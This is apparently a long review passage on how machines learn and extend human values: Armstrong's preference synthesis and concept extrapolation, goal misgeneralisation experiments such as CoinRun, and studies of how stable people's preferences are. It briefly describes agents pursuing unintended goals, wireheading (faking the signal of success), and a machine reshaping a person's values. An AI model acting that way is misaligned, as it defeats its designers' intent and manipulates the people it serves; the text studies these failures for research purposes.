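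Carroll and colleagues also found that the mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. If the story about Bob involved a therapy that he dreaded beforehand and valued afterwards, the numbers could be the same, but most people would want the machine to go ahead. The difference seems to depend on what people think about being changed in a particular way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such views, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one state of mind to another. Armstrong's meta-preferences already do something similar, though his synthesis would still need a rule for cases in which the earlier and later selves have opposite meta-preferences.

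Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and propose controlling the change itself. Drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, they argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including when they are asked what they prefer. They would judge a machine by how it changes someone's values over time. The path of change should be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These conditions are sensible, and the one about reflection would at least rule out converting Bob against his will. But the converted Bob might also approve on reflection, so designers would still have to decide whether to rely on Bob's judgement from before or after the conversion.

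The same problem arises for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants usually try to satisfy the preferences they have inferred so far, although values also shift between generations and when conditions change abruptly. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with these shifts across a population, depending on how people are connected and how much they differ. A single assistant that held someone to her old tastes would mostly affect her, but if everyone had such an assistant, new values might spread less easily.

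## Experiments with trained networks: extending values to unfamiliar cases

Armstrong's sorting robot ends up with a utility function that covers every red cube ("rube") and blue egg ("blegg") in its room. Towards the end of *Full toy model for preference learning*, purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive on the conveyor belt. A purple cube is more like a rube than a blegg, but it isn't really either. Armstrong gives three ways to extend the robot's goal to these objects.

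| Extension | What the robot does with a purple cube | What the extension requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore purple objects | Leaves it alone | A sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a reddish purple cube |
| Scale the reward by resemblance | Puts it in the rube bin for a smaller reward | A measure of how much it resembles a rube |
| Use the two spare bins | Puts it in the bin next to the rube bin | A judgement about which of the four bins suits it best |

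For instance, if a purple cube counted as 60% of a rube, scaling would make it worth 6.28 in the rube bin, compared with 10.46 for a red cube.

The robot's existing preferences don't determine which of these extensions to use. They only compare places where a red cube or a blue egg could be, so the energy-minimising rule has no comparison that involves a purple object. The extensions are the same for every room that contains only rubes and bleggs, so they all have the same energy. Somebody could ask the robot about purple cubes, but it may have no view until they ask. Armstrong expects the choice to depend on how machine learning happens to extend concepts, on defaults that designers pick, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

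The robot next encounters a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. It is nearly round, like an egg, but has flat faces and sharp edges, like a cube. Colour is the robot's strongest connotation for rubes and bleggs, but it doesn't help here because this purple is exactly halfway between red and blue. The next strongest is the sharpness of the edges, perhaps because the robot has sensitive fingers, so it treats the icosahedron as closer to a rube. A robot that paid more attention to roundness could treat it as closer to a blegg, even with exactly the same preferences about ordinary rubes and bleggs.

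Then much stranger things arrive. Some change shape as they move, some float or shine, and some are alive. The robot can press a button that stops these objects from appearing, though this won't bring it any more rubes or bleggs. If it cares only about what goes into the bins, the button is worthless, because it loses nothing by ignoring the strange objects.

But suppose the robot still has the belt values from the first synthesis, so it loses 4.44 when a rube leaves the room and 2 when a blegg does. If an object counts as half rube and half blegg, the robot might then lose ½ × 4.44 + ½ × 2 = 3.22 when the object leaves, and 4.30 or 5.23 when the object goes into the wrong bin. A cautious robot, which gives possible losses more weight than possible gains in unclear situations, might value the button at up to 3.22 for each such object.

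The robot's reason for caution therefore comes from its untidy belt values, but its own meta-preference removes them. Without them, it has no reason to avoid situations it doesn't understand. Armstrong's suggested penalty for ambiguous extreme situations would give it a reason, but designers would have to add that penalty themselves.

### From combining preferences to extending concepts

Armstrong's 2019 agenda concentrated on combining preferences and mostly left it to machine learning to extend them to unfamiliar cases. By 2022 he had moved to a company called Aligned AI and was focusing mainly on extending them. He calls the underlying problem *model splintering*, meaning that the concepts that define a goal break down when the situation or the world model changes. *Concept extrapolation* means extending those concepts to the new situation or world model.

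Armstrong told AXRP that unfamiliar cases form a continuum. At one end, a car in a new colour is still clearly a car. At the other, physicists have had to replace the framework in which they defined energy and mass. Energy still has a clear successor in relativity, but the everyday idea of temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot. A goal that mentioned temperature would have to be redefined in terms of one or both.

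His favourite example from morality is the declaration that all men are created equal. The people who wrote it didn't intend to give women the vote, yet he thinks the suffragettes' cause followed fairly directly from their words. The example shows that people can extend a value a long way without disaster. The extension is also easier to admire in hindsight, because the people judging it grew up with the extended value.

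Armstrong also has a formal version of the idea. A world model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, temperature and volume, and the ideal gas law gives the likely combinations. A model of bouncing atoms has different features, and a translation between the two models shows whether their probabilities match. If they match, the new model only adds detail. Otherwise, the old model contained errors, and a goal that relied on its features may need repair. This formalism can describe almost any change of model, including changes that no method could handle, so it doesn't predict which extensions will succeed. He thought that experiments would be more informative.

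### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple platform video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

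*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. An agent that just became confused in the new setting would be less worrying, because it couldn't use its skills to get something nobody wanted.

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the agent could not learn from experience which one the designers meant. The problem resembles the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, except that this agent didn't have to infer the reward from anyone's behaviour. It received the correct reward throughout training and still learned to do something else.

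The two rules don't have to match perfectly. In another game, agents earn rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained them with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detour delayed their reward.

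The experiments also show that it can be difficult to infer an agent's goal from its network, because different parts of the network can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agents have one component that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the first had learned to move right and the second had come to rely on a particular location, both as substitutes for the coin.

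More varied training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But to vary the training this way, designers must realise that the coin might move and know that the agent should follow it. With purple cubes, they may neither foresee the cubes nor know how the agent should respond to them.

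### Producing several meanings and choosing between them

Another approach is to let the system work out what its reward could have meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in the game *CoinRun* and gave their agent no reward on the new levels. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The Aligned AI agent had similar training, then explored 50 levels where the coin could be anywhere and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

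ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these images with situations that had or hadn't earned a reward in training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at two pictures, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and pick the one that showed success. After that single choice, the agent trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate's scores as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and pursued the average of both candidates.

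| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

An agent that simply moves right picks up more than half of the coins by accident. The standard agent beats this baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, perhaps because it avoids monsters and lava. The agent that used the person's choice beats the baseline by 16.20 points. It also turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall, so it seems to have been pursuing coins instead of collecting them in passing.

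This is a clear improvement, but the paper goes too far in describing the CoinRun challenge as solved, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practiced on levels of the new kind, and the comparison doesn't include an agent that had the same practice but kept the old goal. The person's choice also provided information about the reward, though only one bit. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at those two candidates.

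*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had already described a similar method for classifiers. A network learns several ways to predict the same labels, and is trained to make these predictions statistically independent on unlabelled examples from the new setting. This pushes them to rely on different features. A few labels from the new setting then show which prediction to keep. The method did substantially better when the data did little to determine the right rule.

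Aligned AI also used image tests. In one that Armstrong described to AXRP, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". In later images, the words and expressions don't always match. The system has to detect this, then offer one candidate interpretation based on the words and another based on the expressions. Armstrong treats this as a small model of *wireheading*, in which a machine produces the signal of success without achieving the goal, as when a machine that could edit its own images writes "happy" on them because that is easier than making anyone smile.

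An even simpler test shows that the useful candidate features depend on the unlabelled images. Each image contains one handwritten digit above another, and in training the two always match, so the label "zero" goes with two zeros and "one" with two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. The useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit" if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, but they are different if the images include digits whose left and right halves don't match.

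The new data therefore determine which meanings are worth separating. This keeps the number of candidates manageable, but the system can't prepare for a split it hasn't encountered or considered. For example, before any purple cubes arrive, the sorting robot has no particular reason to work out whether colour matters more than shape.

Someone then has to choose between the candidates, which is easy when the options are a coin and a wall. When nobody knows the answer, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, such as adding the logarithms of the candidates' scores. For example, one plan might score 8 by one candidate and 1 by the other, while a more balanced plan scores 4 by both. The lopsided plan wins by 9 to 8 if the scores are simply added, but the balanced plan wins by about 2.8 to 2.1 if their natural logarithms are added, because raising a low score increases its logarithm more than raising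 a high score by the same amount.

Mixing candidate extensions doesn't help if they are exact opposites. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a man who wants a high bank balance. His behavior so far fits both the extension that he always will and the extension that he will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in what the man says or does, and that a machine should ignore reversals without evidence. This is sensible advice, but it is another normative assumption, since it doesn't come from the record of the man's choices.

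Armstrong also hopes that the right candidate will usually be near the top of the list. If a machine learns from videos of happy people, "make more videos like these" will fit its data perfectly. But a machine with a good model of the world should also find "make actual people happy" fairly easily, because happy people caused the videos. He said in 2022 that he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

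### Searching for the cases that separate two goals

Designers who can generate new situations freely can search for ones where two possible goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training tends to miss these situations. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 per maze on average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it could easily produce a mouse that does this.

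Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the revealing cases are no more common in training than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin will pursue the wrong goal after deployment. Their alternative is to train against the worst case, by choosing the policy π that achieves

min over π of max over levels of (best possible score − score of π).

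The quantity in brackets is the policy's regret on a level. An adversary finds the levels with the greatest regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignored the cheese would have high regret whenever the cheese was elsewhere, so the adversary would keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. If a policy is within a small margin of the best possible result on this measure, it is also within that margin of the best score on any mixture of levels.

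Real adversaries are less thorough. In the mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all succeeded when only 1% did, and some succeeded with even fewer. In the keys and chests task, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it badly estimated how well the agent could have done. The result is more reliable when the adversary and its estimates are better. This is encouraging because more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries.

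The method assumes that a correct reward exists for every strange case the adversary finds. Designers have one for the cheese case, and they might have one for a shopping assistant that learned to avoid white packets instead of sugar, since they would recognise the mistake when they saw it. The adversary could also show them a purple cube, but there would be no correct reward for sorting it if nobody had decided which bin it belonged in.

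### What a network carries over from its training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what a network does with unfamiliar objects when nobody intervenes, and why. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the rest learned one object and then another. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

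The agents' choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations score players. In 89.7% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training didn't reward the agents for being consistent about unfamiliar objects. A network can therefore have reasonably coherent preferences about things it has never encountered, though they may not be the preferences its designers wanted.

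Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both tests separated features that had always appeared together in training. Details of each network's design and training seem to have determined which feature it followed.

Earlier goals also persisted after later training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes its features' values until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplified example below, the target is 4, every feature's value starts at 0 and the network learns all features equally fast.

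| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When training on the red ring begins, red already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so red and ring split the other 2 equally. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, although the red ring was its most recent goal. It would also choose a blue cross over a blue ring, because the cross keeps its 2 points from earlier training and the ring has gained only 1.

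In the full model, the network can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it successfully predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so the details may not apply elsewhere.

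Developers train language models in several stages too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI in a model's initial training data affects how well aligned the model becomes, and that later training weakens these effects without removing them. If so, a developer who wants a model to extend a value in a certain way may have to consider everything the model learned in earlier stages.

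### Armstrong's case for value generalisation

In August 2026 Armstrong published a series of posts proposing a research programme on *value generalisation*, a machine's ability to extend values correctly to situations unlike those in which it learned them. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) divides the task into three components. The machine has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to someone's values, select the features that should decide the case, and then reach a decision and review it, with outside feedback where possible.

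Suppose an assistant that shops for someone avoiding sugar finds a sweetener that didn't exist when she gave her instructions. The assistant would have to realise that the new sweetener matters in a way that new packaging wouldn't, then work out whether she cares about calories, her teeth or how natural her food is. If it couldn't tell, it could at least ask her why she avoids sugar.

Armstrong thinks language models are good at discussing values once someone has described a situation in the right terms, but poor at noticing when the description is wrong. He tested this with a variation on an old story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who responded with a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Anthropic's model Claude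 Fable 5 mentioned the chicken in the original story, but it replied that the fellow was clearly human and didn't consider that he might be a chicken.

This is weak evidence, because many people would misread the puzzle in the same way and Armstrong admits that his wording was misleading. A reader also pointed out that people watching the scene would see a chicken, while the model had only a few words describing it. Armstrong is right that machines will often have to act on incomplete or deliberately deceptive descriptions, but one trick question can't show that they are worse at this than people.

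Armstrong's more important argument is that values lack the external check that facts have. When a scientific concept stops working, scientists can refine it, as they did with heat, or abandon it, as they did with vitalism's life force. Experiments show whether the replacement is better. A machine whose goal is to prevent human suffering can't abandon "suffering" because the concept has become awkward. It must find a replacement, and no measurement can show which one is right. He thinks that unlimited observation and computing power could in principle settle every factual question, but would still leave moral choices to make.

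From this he concludes that progress on extending values will help machines extend factual concepts, but probably not the reverse. He therefore accepts that "a value generalisation project will increase AI capabilities". He would still start the project early, because a sudden gain in ability is less dangerous in a weaker system, and because it is easier to build the method into a system's goals from the start than to add it later.

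The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. A machine that understood people better would at least make fewer factual mistakes about what they meant and could ask them better questions. But Armstrong is right that understanding someone's values is different from acting on them. The distinction matters for language models, which may have learned a good deal about human values without having them as goals.

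Armstrong also argues for doing the work in a company, because a company can keep dangerous methods secret and decide who uses them. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He concedes that the board might have no real power if employees could leave and continue the work elsewhere. Secrecy would also prevent other researchers from finding mistakes, as ACE already illustrates.

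### Whether current models can already generalise

Armstrong believes that current language models lack *strong generalisation*, the ability to work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on, and that similar models are unlikely to develop it. He thinks developers keep fixing failures with new data and adjustments, only for new ones to appear in situations nobody prepared for. Others expect models to become good enough as their skills improve. Armstrong concedes that each side can see the same evidence as strongly confirming its view.

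Armstrong says his programme doesn't depend on his being right about current models. If they can generalise strongly, his research adds less danger, because the ability is coming anyway. The research also becomes more urgent, because a machine that extends its factual concepts well but its values badly could do more harm.

He is cautious about tests that seem to measure progress. ACE could separate "dark" from "tank" after training on pictures in which every tank appeared under a cloudy sky. A large image model could probably pass the same test because its training data already included thousands of tanks in all kinds of weather. Its success would therefore be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar cases. A good test has to control what the system has learned beforehand, which is hard when a model has been trained on much of the internet.

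The designers of the tank test knew the answer, but researchers would need another way to judge a model's answers to questions that people haven't settled.

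## Studies of real people: how stable and consistent their preferences are

When a machine can't tell how to extend someone's values, it can ask her. To use her answers, Armstrong's synthesis needs her comparisons to stay the same when she is asked again, and it needs each comparison to have a weight that doesn't depend on how the question was asked. Psychologists and economists have studied both requirements for more than fifty years, mostly for other reasons.

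### Prices that follow a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students about six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Psychologists call such a starting number an *anchor*.

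Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The average prices for the two wines show both the influence of the digits and the consistent ranking.

| Social security digits | Ordinary wine | Rare wine | Gap | Ratio |
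|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | $3.09 | 1.36 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | $9.64 | 1.35 |

Any one student's prices would look normal on their own. A machine could learn from either group that the rare wine is better, but if it used the gap in dollars as the weight of that preference, the weight would be three times as large for the second group. This would do no harm if the anchor scaled all of a person's weights equally, because Armstrong needs only relative weights, but it would matter if the anchor affected only their preferences about wine.

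Anchors seem to affect the prices people name more than how they rank their options. In another of the experiments, 90 students named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise for several minutes. Those with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. Direct comparisons may therefore be safer evidence of preferences than prices.

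They aren't completely safe, however. Ariely and his co-authors also had 59 people choose between the noise and a drink made of Gatorade and vinegar. Some had first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to the drink, and others three minutes. To avoid the drink, the first group would then accept 82 seconds of noise on average, and the second group 162 seconds. No money was involved, but people still had to find an exchange rate between two experiences, and the first duration they considered influenced it.

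Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable values, picks a point in it with her first answer, and keeps her later answers consistent with that point. To test this, they asked 44 students how much they would need to be paid to listen to three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the third noise, students who had started with the 10-cent anchor asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63, even though the first group had just seen the 90-cent anchor and the second the 10-cent one. If Ariely and colleagues are right, the first few questions a machine asks could influence a person's weights more than all the later ones.

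*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies suggesting that people may have no settled sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

### Later attempts to find the effect

Anchoring has turned out to be weaker than these experiments suggested. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between the anchor and the price people stated, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the six products in the original experiment.

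Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found no clear effect of anchoring. Their 316 participants each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price (the anchor), said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The fifth with the highest anchors asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the original experiment, the fifth with the highest anchors offered two to three times as much as the fifth with the lowest.

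The die may explain the difference, since nobody who rolls it can think the result is a hint about the wine. Ioannidis and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with real payments and found anchoring only where participants could have taken the number as information. Social security digits are a doubtful case, because about a third of the participants in one earlier study said they had thought their digits were informative. The 2020 meta-analysis still classed such digits as random, which may be why it found a correlation of 0.21 for random anchors.

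Small samples have exaggerated the effect of anchoring too. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that anchoring experiments routinely have less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect. Experiments with such a low chance tend to detect an effect only when they overestimate it. They repeated a study in which an anchor had apparently raised people's bids by 31%, this time with a 96% chance of detecting a real effect. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the new estimate as 3.4%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

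So a shopper probably won't change what she would pay for wine because of a number she knows is meaningless. But the numbers in a machine's questions could still influence her answers, because they will rarely look meaningless to her. When asked whether she would give up biscuits for an extra month of life, she may reasonably suppose that eating biscuits shortens her life by about a month.

### Choosing, pricing and the order of questions

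Another kind of inconsistency has held up much better. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 |

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless methods had produced the result. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with real payments and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted.

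A common explanation is that people who choose between bets look mostly at the chances of winning, whereas people who set a price start from the prize and don't adjust far enough. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. She seems to prefer the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. These preferences form a circle, like the stamp collector's, and with equal weights Armstrong's rule would treat all three options as equally good.

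That verdict doesn't fit her answers, which are systematic. She favors one bet whenever she chooses between them and the other whenever she sets a price. If the machine asked more questions of both kinds, it would get an average that depends on how many of each it asked, rather than an underlying preference between the bets. Armstrong might rely on the choices alone, since his one-step hypotheticals are mostly comparisons. But he also needs to know how strong each preference is, and questions about strength are closer to pricing.

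Question order still affected answers decades later. In 1980 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the 1950 survey about communist and American journalists. Opinion had become more liberal, but 55% of Americans supported the communist journalists when asked about them first, compared with 75% when asked about the American journalists first. Schuman and Presser also found that support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was 61% when that question came first and 48% when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby.

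Abortion and press freedom are serious enough subjects that people are unlikely to answer at random. The earlier question seems to have brought a particular consideration to mind, such as fairness between countries or the contrast between a medical reason and a personal one. That fits Armstrong's picture of separate partial preferences quite well. It also means that a single answer reveals only how the person weighed the considerations she had in mind at the time.

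### People who defend choices they didn't make

The reasons people give for their choices may be unreliable, which matters if a machine asks for them when someone's answers conflict. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named this *choice blindness*.

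*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found a similar effect with moral opinions, so the effect isn't limited to preferences between strangers' faces, which may be too weak to remember. Its 160 participants rated their agreement with a series of statements, and a trick questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view. In further experiments by the same group, people later tended to prefer the face they wrongly believed they had chosen, so a false report of a preference can help create it.

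This weakens the attractive safeguard of having a machine show the shopper a summary of her values and ask whether it is right. She may catch a mistake, but she may also accept it, explain why she has always felt that way, and feel that way more strongly afterwards.

### Whether people's own rules can settle conflicts

Armstrong hopes that meta-preferences will resolve many of the conflicts among a person's preferences. The nearest thing to a test of this is Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which 110 people, mostly undergraduates, chose between *lotteries*, gambles with known prizes and odds.

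Participants first considered six rules that economists regard as basic to consistent choice. One was transitivity, which the stamp collector breaks. It requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them every conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

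A machine would need to learn a person's higher preference separately from her ordinary ones, find where they clash, and let her resolve any conflict without assuming that the higher preference takes priority.

Participants adopted the rules about 85% of the time. Those who adopted a rule still broke it on 30% of the occasions when they could have, compared with 24% for those who hadn't adopted it. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a machine couldn't have worked out from their choices which rules they wanted to follow. The table shows how they dealt with the conflicts for four of the rules and for all six together.

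| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra option shouldn't change which of two lotteries is better | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
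| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When people did settle a conflict, they usually kept the rule. One participant, who had switched all the choices that broke the rule, said they were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". This supports Armstrong's idea that people can often say which of their preferences should give way. Their wish to repair circular preferences is especially encouraging, because his synthesis has to remove these anyway.

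Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would obey any rule they had adopted. One opposite rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants adopted the opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices broke one, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%. But in an online follow-up with 500 people, which used only the rule about mixing lotteries and its opposite, participants changed their choices to fit the two rules equally often, in 31% of conflicts each.

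The unresolved conflicts may partly reflect fatigue. In a version of the study where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they adopted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of these conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A person could settle only a tiny fraction of the conflicts among millions of partial preferences, so a machine would have to predict most of her verdicts.

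### Two reassessments of the experiment

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found only two rules, transitivity and the rule about extra options, for which people were more inclined to correct their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They suggest that rules about mixed lotteries may be too complicated for people to recognise when they have broken them.

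Their conclusion that people don't regard the other violations as mistakes is stronger than the data allow. One of the four remaining rules is that someone who chooses A over B should always do so. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed the choices to fit it 79% of the time. But few participants had both adopted and broken the opposite rule, so there were only seven cases for comparison.

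Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about extra options on 451 new participants online. The result held but was weaker. People who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for those who had broken its opposite. 51% of participants adopted the opposite rule, although following it would have meant rejecting the option they had just chosen. Many of them can't have understood what they were agreeing to, and a machine could easily mistake such an answer for a meta-preference.

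Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the original design favoured the rules. Showing sensible rules beside their absurd opposites may have made the sensible ones more attractive, and the display gave people no reason to reject them. They removed the opposites, called the remaining rules "choice assistants", and had participants review all their choices relating to a rule together. They also used lotteries in which a person could see what she would have won by choosing differently, as in this example.

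| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the third rule in the earlier table. Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for the second. Someone who picks the first still has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that she could have had €30. She might break the rule to avoid that regret.

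Among 237 participants, support for the four rules in this version ranged from 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the rule and correcting their choices, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

The two experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest, because Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had adopted a rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues included people who never wanted it. Someone without a meta-preference for consistency has nothing to correct, and Armstrong's synthesis would not impose consistency on them. But support for the rules also varied with the presentation, and Armstrong would give little weight to verdicts that change in this way. These experiments compared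 different groups, so they don't show how many people would change their verdicts if the presentation changed.

They also concern the form of choices, and the prizes were at most $30 or €60. Wanting to be consistent about lotteries is very different from wanting to be generous or to give up sugar. Neither experiment measured how strongly people held the rules, so neither can test Armstrong's proposal that how much a meta-preference changes a preference's weight should depend on the meta-preference's own weight.

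### Interviews by language models

A language model can adapt its questions to what a person says, which a questionnaire can't. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had models interview people about the articles they liked to read, the format a valid email address should have, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some interviews used open questions, and others used yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases. The researchers then tested how well a model could use the conversation to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

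The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and participants found them less effort. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This is an advantage for predicting a person's next answer, but it is unclear whether the model discovered the person's view of stealing bread or helped her form one.

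*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that people changed nearly a fifth of their answers to a standard social survey when they retook it two weeks later. The study also measured how much a longer conversation helps a language model predict those answers. An AI interviewer spent two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, and a model then used the transcripts to answer the survey as each person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers, while the people matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did. The interview clearly helped, since a model that knew only their demographic details did 71% as well.

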